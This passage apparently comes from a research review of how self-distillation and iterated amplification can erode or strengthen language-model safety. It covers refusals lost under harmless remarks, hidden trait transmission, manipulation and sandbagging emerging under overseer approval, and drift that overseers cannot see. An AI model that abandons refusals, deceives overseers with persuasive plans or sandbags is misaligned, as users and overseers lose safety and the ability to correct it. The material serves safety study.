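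Let d be a model's log-odds of showing a trait minus the initial model's. A short training run covers only part of the distance to this optimum, so we replace 1/β with a smaller number, κ, for the strength of one cycle. Each cycle multiplies d by 1 + κ if it starts from the previous cycle's weights, or by κ if it restarts from the initial weights.

Suppose the initial model shows a trait 10% of the time, the seeded model shows it 12% of the time, and κ is 0.5. With weights carried over, the rate reaches 34% after five cycles and 95% after eight. With restarts, it drops to 11% after one cycle and soon returns to 10%. So growth can start from a difference that is hard to measure. In the real runs, the early models also scored about the same as the initial one.

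By the same arithmetic, a restart offers only limited protection, because κ can exceed 1. At the optimum, κ equals 1/β, which would be between 2.5 and 40 for the values of β that Roe and colleagues tried. Their models were probably far from the optimum, since in the main runs they trained for a single pass over at most 160 pairs. Longer or more intense cycles might amplify a trait despite restarts, as the one exception suggests.

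Real preferences can also push a model in a consistent direction, since users may keep rewarding flattery or excessive caution. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found that choosing among a model's own answers can amplify even a bias that nobody prefers, if the biased answers tend to be better in other ways.

### Twenty refusals and a harmless remark

Abdel Sadek and colleagues started with a value their models already had. They chose 20 harmful requests that Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B, two open-weight models, answered safely. Qwen declined 19 of them outright, while Phi-4 often changed the subject to a safe related topic. The researchers then trained each model on its own answers to these requests.

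The teacher's privileged context was a short remark. In the off-policy version, the teacher read the remark and then wrote the training answer. In the on-policy version, the student wrote the answer, and the teacher saw the remark after the answer. The updated model became the teacher after every answer, so six passes through the 20 requests made 120 rounds.

The remarks were "Excellent", "I like Owls" and, as a control, "Do not help with my request". Adding "Excellent" or "I like Owls" to the untrained model's prompts did not raise compliance.

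They measured compliance with SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests that did not include the training prompts. After off-policy training with "Excellent", compliance rose from 31% to 97% in Qwen and from 26% to 94% in Phi-4. The remark about owls raised Phi-4's compliance to 89%. On-policy training had a smaller but still large effect: "Excellent" raised compliance to between 47% and 57% in the two models, and the owl remark raised it to 73% in Qwen. The control remark lowered compliance or left it about the same, so repeatedly training a model on its own answers with arbitrary added text is not enough to cause the damage.

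The models' scores on school mathematics and on following instructions didn't fall, so those benchmarks gave no warning.

These figures come from the most misaligned usable epoch (pass through the training requests) of each run. To choose it, the researchers took the geometric mean of each epoch's scores on two sets of harmful requests held out for this purpose, and picked the epoch with the highest mean. They excluded models that produced broken text in more than 5% of answers, as all of them eventually would with enough training. The results therefore show how far the process can go, and the average epoch would look better. But choosing among epochs can't by itself explain the rise from 31% to 97%, and the control remark produced no comparable rise under the same selection rule.

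Compliance rates also overstate how much harmful help the models gave. Some models scored far lower on StrongREJECT, a second benchmark that grades how harmful each answer is. One Qwen model complied with 72% of the requests in SORRY-Bench but averaged 18% on StrongREJECT.

### Simulated users and harmless prompts

A fixed remark is artificial feedback, so the researchers replaced it with two simulated users, both played by Qwen3 8B. One was an enthusiastic learner and the other valued practicality. The researchers told both to accept refusals and never press for an answer. In the on-policy experiment, the users began by thanking the model for declining. Qwen3 14B's compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 64% off-policy and 55% on-policy.

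This user is less neutral than it sounds, because its instructions allowed only positive feedback. Once the model started giving unsafe answers, the user praised those too. The experiment shows that praising the model's refusals didn't preserve them, but a real user with harmless intentions might object when the answers changed.

The type of prompt also mattered. In preliminary tests, compliance did not rise when all the training prompts were random harmless ones, but the researchers found particular sets of harmless prompts that weakened refusals. They also mixed harmful and random harmless prompts, keeping the total at 20. The table shows compliance on SORRY-Bench after training with "Excellent".

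| Harmful prompts in training | Qwen3 14B, off-policy | Qwen3 14B, on-policy | Phi-4 14B, off-policy | Phi-4 14B, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31% | 31% | 26% | 26% |
| 15 of 20 | 88% | 49% | 99% | 79% |
| 10 of 20 | 84% | 48% | 94% | 98% |
| 5 of 20 | 72% | 14% | 90% | 75% |

Harmless prompts reduced the damage in Qwen, and in one case reversed it, but they didn't protect Phi-4. Each figure comes from one trained model, and the learning rate varied, so the individual figures warrant some caution. For example, Phi-4's 98% came from a learning rate five times as high as the one used for its on-policy result with harmful prompts alone.

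The effect generally grew with model size. Across six Qwen3 models trained off-policy with "Excellent", compliance fell slightly in the smallest (0.6 billion parameters) but rose in the largest (32 billion) by 64 points on SORRY-Bench and 65 on StrongREJECT. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that larger models respond more strongly to their context, which gives the teacher more influence. Smaller models also complied more often to begin with, so their compliance had less room to rise.

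### Refusals lost in ordinary distillation

Refusals can also weaken in a single round of distillation on harmless tasks. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (September 2026), Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues distilled three small chat models on about 15,000 everyday instructions. Each student learned half from reference answers and half from the soft labels of a larger model in the same family. The experiment tests whether refusals survive training that doesn't involve them, although it isn't strict self-distillation.

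The researchers formatted the training text both with and without the special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the chat model's begins. They tested all the models in the table with the markers. The percentages are the share of harmful requests that succeeded.

| Student and benchmark | Before | Distilled with markers | Distilled without markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12% | 40% | 30% |
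| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16% | 51% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 18% | 31% | 18% |

The damage occurred even without soft labels. Gemma reached 53% after fine-tuning on the reference answers alone, with markers. Something in ordinary instruction training seems to weaken refusals, with or without a teacher.

As with hidden preferences, the result depended on the format of the test, because distilling without the markers protected the students mainly when the test included markers. When Budathoki and colleagues tested without markers, the Gemma student distilled without them complied with 41% of SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 20% for the original model. The Qwen student distilled the same way complied with 58%, compared with 45% before training and 54% for the student distilled with markers.

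When the researchers gave teacher and student different formats, nearly all the damage disappeared. Llama's rate on HarmBench was 13% when only the student had markers and 11% when only the teacher did. The researchers conclude that the student's format is the main cause. However, Llama's rate was 30% when neither had markers, so a match between the formats seems to matter at least as much.

The refusal direction is the average difference between a model's activations for harmful and harmless prompts. After distillation without markers, its cosine with the original direction was between 0.97 and 0.99, but with markers it fell to between 0.53 and 0.75. Distillation with markers therefore changed the models' internal activations as well as the wording of their answers.

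### Self-distillation that strengthens refusals

The same kind of teacher that eroded refusals in the October experiments can strengthen them when given a different context. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) added an instruction to each harmful prompt, saying that the prompt was harmful and that the model should refuse. They kept the answers that a separate safety model accepted. They then removed the instruction from the prompts and fine-tuned the original model on those answers, along with its ordinary answers to harmless prompts. In Qwen3-8B, the average rate of unsafe answers and needless refusals fell from 19.6% to 4.5%.

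Without the instruction, the same model's average was 21.3%, no better than before training. In that version, Lee and colleagues sampled five answers to each prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. A prompt that the model answers safely 70% of the time has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of being kept, so the training data consisted mostly of prompts the model already handled well. Training on this data is close to plain copying and had about as little effect. However, *some generalizations of emergent misalignment*, a preliminary class project, found that models became better aligned and more coherent after training on their own regenerated outputs, so plain copying may sometimes help a little.

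In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (May 2026), Fu, Yu and colleagues used a safety instruction with on-policy training. The "safety tax" is the loss of reasoning ability that often comes with safety training. The teacher was a frozen copy of the model that was given an instruction encouraging refusal when the prompt was harmful and one encouraging helpfulness when it was harmless.

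The researchers wrote 30 candidate safety instructions and chose the one that most often turned an unsafe answer from the untrained model into a safe one. In tests of three instructions on three models, this success rate ranged from 9% to 78%, and higher rates always went with fewer harmful answers after training.

The table compares their method with their reproduction of Lee and colleagues' fixed-answer method. The reasoning score is the average over five benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming.

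| Model | Harmful answers before | After on-policy training | Reasoning before | After on-policy training | After training on fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9% | 15.4% | 51.7% | 48.0% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2% | 3.9% | 71.4% | 72.0% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3% | 1.9% | 84.0% | 86.6% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3% | 32.3% | 61.2% | 60.9% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 54.8% | 8.8% | 73.0% | 71.8% | 71.1% |

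Refusals became much stronger with less harm to reasoning, but the models also refused between 4% and 12% of harmless requests, up from less than 2%. Resistance to deliberate attacks was uneven. Forcing the start of an unsafe answer never worked against two of the Qwen models, but in three of the five models, an automated attacker that kept revising its requests succeeded more often than it did against the fixed-answer method.

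It is uncertain how much on-policy training adds. In Lee and colleagues' comparison on Qwen3-0.6B, on-policy training had a safety average of 28.9% and a reasoning score of 45.7%, compared with 29.7% and 44.0% for training on fixed answers. It took 37 hours instead of three. When they added a penalty for changing the answers to harmless prompts, the fixed-answer method had a safety average of 26.4% and a reasoning score of 45.5%. Lee's and Fu's groups used different instructions, and only Fu's group trained all the weights.

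Other versions use the same principle. In *PolicyAlign* (2026), the teacher reads a written safety policy. *EOPSA* (2026) identifies two weaknesses of training on every token: the teacher's guidance fails late in an answer that has already become unsafe, and the instruction changes the style of the text as well as its safety.

### What separates the two studies

Most of Roe and colleagues' runs restarted each cycle, while those of Abdel Sadek and colleagues carried weights over. This may help explain why their results differed, but carrying weights over was not enough to amplify a trait. When Roe and colleagues let one model train continuously on its own documents, they found no significant amplification. In chat fine-tuning, hopelessness grew again in 16 of 30 repeats with carried-over weights, compared with 20 of 30 with restarts.

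The teacher's context is another possible cause, but it was not enough by itself to raise compliance. Compliance did not rise when Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran off-policy training with "Excellent" and a teacher frozen at its initial weights, or when they fine-tuned the initial model on the 20 safe answers as hard labels.

The table combines the main experiments from both papers.

| Study and method | Departure from plain copying | Teacher | Student's weights each round | Result |
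|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roe and colleagues, documents | None | Updated | Restart | 12 of 270 runs amplified |
| Roe and colleagues, documents | None | Updated | Carry over | No significant amplification |
| Roe and colleagues, DPO | Preference for the newest model | Updated | Restart | Mostly no amplification |
| Roe and colleagues, DPO | Preference for the newest model | Updated | Carry over | Reliable amplification |
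| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, off-policy | Harmless remark | Frozen | Carry over | No rise in compliance |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, off-policy | Harmless remark | Updated | Carry over | Compliance up to 97% |

Large changes occurred reliably only when something consistently pushed the model away from plain copying, and each new push acted on a model already changed by the last one. On this reading, the two studies agree. Plain copying doesn't push a model in any particular direction on average, so its traits stay or fade, but a preference or a remark can push it the same way every round.

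This also fits the simple prediction that the effect of a teacher's extra context compounds only if each student becomes the next teacher. The direction of the effect is puzzling, because "Excellent" did not make the untrained model more compliant.

### Changes in the first few tokens

The opening words of a model's answers may explain this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared Qwen's probabilities before and during training at each position in its answers. The difference grew as training went on and was largest in the first few tokens, which usually determine whether a model refuses. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, the safety instruction also changed the teacher's probabilities most within the first ten tokens, and much less after the thirtieth.

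Suppose a model starts its answer to a harmful request with "Sure" 0.1% of the time, and a friendly remark triples the odds. With the remark, the teacher says "Sure" 0.3% of the time, a change that a test with 440 requests would be unlikely to detect. If the student learns this rate and becomes the next teacher with the same remark, six rounds multiply the odds by 3⁶ = 729, and the rate reaches 42%. If the teacher is frozen, the rate stays at 0.3%. An instruction not to help would lower the odds instead, which would explain the control result.

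If the sampled answers are still refusals, only soft labels would pass on such a shift. That would explain why fine-tuning on the 20 safe answers as hard labels was harmless.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, and they did not measure whether "Excellent" makes helpful openings slightly more likely before training. Researchers could easily test the hypothesis by measuring that effect for many remarks in the untrained model and checking whether it predicts which ones erode refusals.

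### Added traits and existing refusals

The two studies also tested different kinds of values. Roe and colleagues tested whether traits they had added with a small amount of fine-tuning grew, while Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether refusals the developers had trained into their models disappeared. Such refusals might be especially fragile if they depend on the first few tokens of an answer, whereas a trait such as misanthropy can appear anywhere in it.

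The evidence doesn't distinguish this explanation from the others. The DPO runs show that an added trait can change greatly when training pushes it repeatedly, and the frozen-teacher run shows that existing refusals can survive, but neither study put both through the same procedure. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani tested seven other methods, which train a model to answer similarly across related prompts or samples, on 108 models deliberately trained to misbehave. The effects on that misbehaviour varied widely.

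### An experiment that would decide

Neither paper combines an updated teacher that sees the harmless remark with a student that restarts from the initial weights every round. Researchers could test this combination with Qwen3 14B, the same 20 requests and "Excellent", training each student until it closely matched its teacher's probabilities. That student, with the remark added, would be the next teacher.

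If compliance stayed near 31%, the damage would depend on carrying weights over, and restarting would be an effective defence. If it rose towards 97%, carrying weights over would not matter much, because each teacher would pass its shift to the next student through the soft labels. The experiment would also need to vary how thoroughly each student trains, since a student that learns only a small part of the shift would look safe for the same reason that short DPO cycles did.

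Three further comparisons would test the remaining explanations. In the first, a frozen teacher would write new answers in every pass. In the existing test it kept supplying the same 20, so the lack of fresh answers could have protected the model. The second would leave the first ten tokens out of the loss. If refusals then survived, this would show that they are lost through training on the opening words. In the third, the model would start with a seeded trait, such as superstitious optimism, so that researchers could track both the trait and the refusals through the same rounds.

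The researchers should fix the number of updates in advance and report results for every epoch. They should also measure the probability of a helpful opening directly, because a benchmark score may not move until the change is large.

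## What follows for iterated amplification and distillation

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's proposal for training an AI that is more capable than people but still acts as they want. It repeats two steps. In amplification, a trusted person works with many copies of the current model, and the team does better than either could alone. In distillation, a new model learns to imitate the team's output. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. The team combines answers to easier questions to produce a training signal for harder ones.

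Every round of IDA after the first trains a model on text that an earlier model helped write, so the evidence on self-training applies to IDA too.

### How a round works

Ajeya Cotra's summary, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), uses a personal assistant as its example. H is the human overseer and A[n] is the model after round n.

1. H trains A[0] by a cautious method such as imitation, so that it writes emails and plans meetings roughly as H would.
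2. H takes on a harder job with the help of many copies of A[0]. One copy finds a time for the client's team meetings, another chooses the client's lunch, a third balances the client's budget, and H combines the results.
3. A new model, A[1], learns to produce the team's results directly, without the cost of running the team.
4. H works with copies of A[1], and that team's results train A[2].

Each round computes A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n])). H stays the same, but the assistant H consults improves. If A[0] is useless and H can consult two copies on each question, A[1] imitates one person, A[2] imitates a team of three, and A[n] imitates a team of 2ⁿ − 1. Ten rounds give a team of 1,023 people, and twenty give more than a million.

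In practice, distillation loses some ability each time. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020) says that a round takes a model from ability X to X + a − d, where a is the gain from amplification and d is the loss from distillation. The model improves only if a is larger than d. Distillation can train the model to imitate the team's answers or to give answers the team approves of. In comments on that document, Christiano says he prefers training on approval.

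### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero is a program that learned the board game Go from scratch, without human games to copy. The AI company DeepMind announced it in *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017). A day later, Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) called it a proof of concept for his own approach.

The program learns to estimate from a board position which move it will eventually choose and who will win. Before each move it runs 1,600 steps of a tree search, which uses these estimates to decide which continuations to explore. Training then shifts the program's move probabilities towards the result of the search. For example, the program might at first give three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If the search finds that the second move is best, the new targets might be 20%, 75% and 5%. The next search starts from better guesses and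 so finds better moves. The search is the amplification, and training the program to predict its result is the distillation.

Iterated amplification differs from AlphaGo Zero in how success is tested. Every game of Go ends, and the rules determine who won. If the program overrates a position, the search steers towards it, the program loses from there, and training on those losses corrects the estimate. An assistant that overrates a flattering summary gets no such correction. A reader, Charlie Steiner, pointed out that an actual winner keeps the program's estimates tied to reality. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is in a real sense "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general, and more likely to be stable. In IDA, the outside information about values comes from H, who sees more and more of the work through copies of the model.

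### Why alignment might survive

The argument for IDA is an induction. A[0] imitates a trusted person, so it should be aligned. If amplification and distillation both preserve alignment, then A[1] is aligned, and so is every model after it. Each team is also more capable than the model it trains, so it should catch mistakes that H alone would miss. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues more briefly that every ability and behaviour of the stronger AI originates in human supervision.

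The induction is fragile if taken strictly. If each round has a 99% chance of preserving alignment, the chance that fifty rounds in a row do so is only 61%. Christiano therefore relies on corrigibility, a property that tolerates more error. It is a disposition to keep people in control and let them correct mistakes. A corrigible assistant painting a wall tries to use the colour the user wants. If it wrongly guesses blue, the user can correct it, and it will switch to the right colour.

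Corrigibility might even make errors shrink. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes Christiano's argument that an agent with slightly distorted preferences would build successors that share the distortion, which could grow from one to the next. A corrigible agent would instead want its successors to share the overseer's preferences, even if its own were slightly off. Christiano calls this a broad basin of attraction, because models that start anywhere inside it should move towards the centre. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes the idea as an abstract picture of ordinary engineering, in which people test a system, understand its faults and design fixes. If so, errors would shrink only to the extent that people can find the faults.

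In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that the scheme was doomed. His own list of possible dealbreakers included errors that amplification makes larger. Wei Dai won half the money for points about how hard it is to learn corrigibility in small pieces.

### Armstrong's objections

Stuart Armstrong objects, in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), that "preserving alignment" is not well defined. A spam filter is aligned as long as it can't influence which messages people send. A model is therefore aligned only relative to certain tasks, T[n], and the policies it can choose from, P[n]. A careful process might ensure that the next model, A[n+1], is still aligned on T[n] with P[n]. But each new round is meant to give the model harder tasks and more options, which the inductive argument for alignment doesn't cover. A model may behave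 well in round 10 only because it lacks the power to do harm, then behave badly in round 11 with the same aims.

Christiano replied with a stronger definition, under which an aligned model takes no misaligned actions and also judges more capable models in a way that passes both properties on to them. Armstrong accepted that this would carry through the induction but found it far less intuitive. H would have to make sure that A[0] judges A[1] well, that A[1] judges A[2] well, and so on up the chain. The definition closes the logical gap but makes the whole chain depend on subtle dispositions in the first and weakest model.

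Armstrong also explains how manipulation could arise without anyone intending it. H runs several copies of a model on a problem and stops as soon as one produces an acceptable plan. Training on the accepted plans then favours whatever wins H's approval fastest. Suppose 1% of plans are persuasive but misleading, and H is twice as likely to accept a misleading plan as any other. The odds that a plan is misleading then double each round, so misleading plans make up 14% of the total after four rounds and 91% after ten. By then, H would be judging the plans with the help of summaries from the same models.

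Armstrong compares the process to a random walk in the space of minds, because each step follows imperfect local tests and nobody has specified where the process should end. The usual answer is that corrigible models don't need to know where it should end, because they help people stay in control throughout. Christiano admitted to "many possible concerns" about his use of corrigibility, but did not see why inconsistent human values in particular would be a problem.

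Another critic worried that alignment would fail at once in extreme situations, which are hard to test. Christiano answered that a model would certainly fall back on habits from ordinary cases, and that the important question was whether it stayed corrigible. He thought corrigibility was probably easy enough to learn, but he was less confident that anyone could prevent catastrophic failures in situations unlike the training data.

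Armstrong mostly left distillation alone because he considered its success an empirical question. Experiments on self-training have since provided some evidence.

### What distillation keeps and changes

Distillation can absorb much of what amplification adds, because much of the added work is parallel. A team of 1,023 people who each consult two others has only ten levels, and everyone on the same level can work at once. Training can store this parallel work, but it can't generally store long serial calculations. Each round of amplification adds another level, so the serial part also grows. If the model had to keep its answers to a fixed length, it would eventually lose as much in distillation as it gained from amplification.

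The new model also has to imitate a team that saw the helpers' answers, without seeing those answers itself. This is a form of context distillation, which Kim and colleagues found can teach a model to write as if it already knew the answer. In IDA, this false confidence could mislead the next team about which answers to check.

Distillation can easily lose rare behaviour as if it were noise, especially if every student starts from new random weights. A good overseer might ask for confirmation before an irreversible action, but only one task in a thousand may call for this. Corrigibility in extreme situations would consist largely of such rare behaviour.

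Common tendencies can become stronger. Suppose 60% of the copies read an ambiguous instruction strictly, the rest read it loosely, and H follows the majority of three copies. If each new model imitates the result, the share of strict readings rises to 65%, 72%, 80%, 90% and 97% over five rounds. This helps if the strict reading is correct, but if both readings are reasonable, the process has nearly eliminated one of them without anyone choosing to.

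Traits can also pass to the next model through data that does not mention them, especially when the models share weights. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) tested whether this continues over many rounds. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded every answer that contained words. A fresh copy of the original model trained on the remaining lists and then wrote the lists for the next copy. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers to questions about animals, while the fine-tuned model mentioned them in every answer. Its student mentioned owls in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth-generation students did so in 21.1%.

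These figures are averages over three chains. The researchers chose two of the three starting models because an unusually large share of their lists passed the filter, so the results may not be typical. Still, the experiment is a counterexample to the claim that every behaviour comes from human supervision. An overseer could have read and approved every list without seeing any sign of owls.

Christiano has argued that misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures, which a careful designer can leave out. In experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, models stopped refusing harmful requests even though nobody had rewarded harmful answers, which is a difficult case for this view.

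### Drift and correction

A simple model shows how much correction IDA needs. Let D(n) be the drift after round n, in percentage points away from the behaviour H wants. In each round, the overseer's team removes a share c of the existing drift and distillation adds a further amount b:

D(n+1) = (1 − c) D(n) + b.

If each round of distillation adds one point of drift and the team corrects nothing, the drift reaches 50 points after 50 rounds. If the team removes a fifth of the accumulated drift each round, the drift levels off at 1/0.2 = 5 points, where each correction removes as much as the round adds. This supports the idea of a basin of attraction, because distillation can be imperfect as long as the team keeps correcting the errors.

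However, the team can remove only the drift it can see. The table shows the total drift, in percentage points, when the team removes a fifth of the visible drift each round.

| Share of new drift that is hidden | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| One tenth | 5.0 | 9.5 | 14.5 |
| Half | 7.2 | 27.5 | 52.5 |
| All | 10 | 50 | 100 |

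Over a long chain, finding hidden drift matters more than correcting visible drift faster. If a tenth of each round's drift is hidden, doubling the correction rate would lower the total drift after 100 rounds from 14.5 to about 12, while halving the hidden share would lower it to about 10.

Real drift may not add up so steadily. If each round moved the model one point in a random direction, the typical drift after fifty uncorrected rounds would be only about seven points. But drift can also compound. In the earlier preference-training example, the difference from the initial model grew by half in every round. If the team removed a fifth of that difference each round, it would still grow by 20% a round. They would have to remove more than a third to stop the growth.

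The correction rate may also fall, because the team includes copies of the model that is drifting. *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026) gives an example of a teacher changing along with its student. The researchers tested versions of Qwen3-8B from different points in its training on the same wrong answers. Over training, both the student and the teacher copy, which could see the correct solution, became less likely to stop after a wrong solution and more likely to continue with a word such as "Wait". That change was useful, but a harmful one could spread in the same way and make the team less likely to object to it.

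### Evidence for the safeguards

Limiting continual training has the most direct support. Based on their preference-training experiments, Roe and colleagues recommend limiting the number of consecutive rounds that carry weights over. They also advise developers to watch for faults that human raters tend to reward, such as exaggerated positivity and excessive hedging. A less obvious risk is that raters who prefer cautious answers might reinforce sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests of its abilities. The experiments used small datasets and only a few model families, so the results may not hold for the largest systems.

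Restarting every round from trusted weights is the strictest limit, and it doesn't have to reduce capability. In a preliminary experiment with a 122-billion-parameter research agent, *AREX* (2026) had a partly trained agent redo its training problems, then trained a fresh copy of the base model on the accepted attempts. The copy scored 57.1 on BrowseComp, a test of web research, compared with 52.3 for a model trained on the original examples. The researchers left the method out of their final system and warned that such data can pass on or amplify the biases of the agent that generated it.

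A restart removes only what is stored in the weights. The preference for owls survived ten restarts because it passed through the data. Liu and Han found that after StableLM-2-1.6B trained on its own text for three rounds, the quality and variety of its writing were about the same with or without restarts. In IDA, the updated team would be another way for a trait to survive a restart.

In experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, keeping the teacher frozen prevented the loss of refusals, but IDA needs an overseer that improves. A possible compromise is to preserve only certain behaviour. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trains one model both as an assistant and as an observer that answers questions about the assistant. Because the two share weights, training the observer also changes the assistant. The researchers therefore used on-policy distillation to keep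 the assistant's behaviour close to its original state, and its capabilities survived. Otherwise, the observer might have learned to describe the assistant's earlier behaviour rather than its current behaviour. An IDA developer could use the same method to keep refusals close to those of a trusted model, but would have to know in advance which behaviours to protect.

Outside data works well against random drift but less well against a steady push in one direction. In IDA, H continually supplies outside data. In a simple mixing model where H supplies a third of every training example and the helpers supply the rest, less than 2% of an initial error would remain after ten rounds. But that assumes the helpers don't influence H, and Armstrong objects that they will. Data from people who haven't read the models' summaries would be safer. Roe and colleagues suggest alternating preference training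 with training on a fixed, carefully chosen dataset, but they have not tested this.

Of these safeguards, only testing between rounds can reveal hidden drift, provided the tests examine something the drift affects. In Vo and colleagues' experiment, the tenth-generation student models never mentioned owls when run without Qwen's default system prompt, so a test of their answers would have missed their preference for owls. A probe of the models' internal activations still detected the preference on every prompt. However, the researchers had built the probe from models they knew preferred owls, so they had to know which preference to look for.

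They also measured how a tenth-generation student's activations differed from the original model's, then added a scaled-up version of that difference to the original model as it wrote. The original model began to mention owls, even without the system prompt. As a more general test, evaluators could exaggerate the change from each round and look for anything unexpected in the output. So far, the evidence comes from one trait in one model.

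Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose checking the training prompts before a round begins. Their method scores each prompt by estimating how much a training step on it would raise the probability of harmful answers relative to safe ones. Off-policy training with "Excellent" on high-scoring harmless prompts raised compliance with harmful requests from 31% to 83% in Qwen3 14B and from 26% to 70% in Phi-4 14B. The scores could help developers remove such prompts. But the method needs examples of the harmful behaviour, which the researchers took from a model that was already misaligned, so it can guard only against failures developers have seen before.
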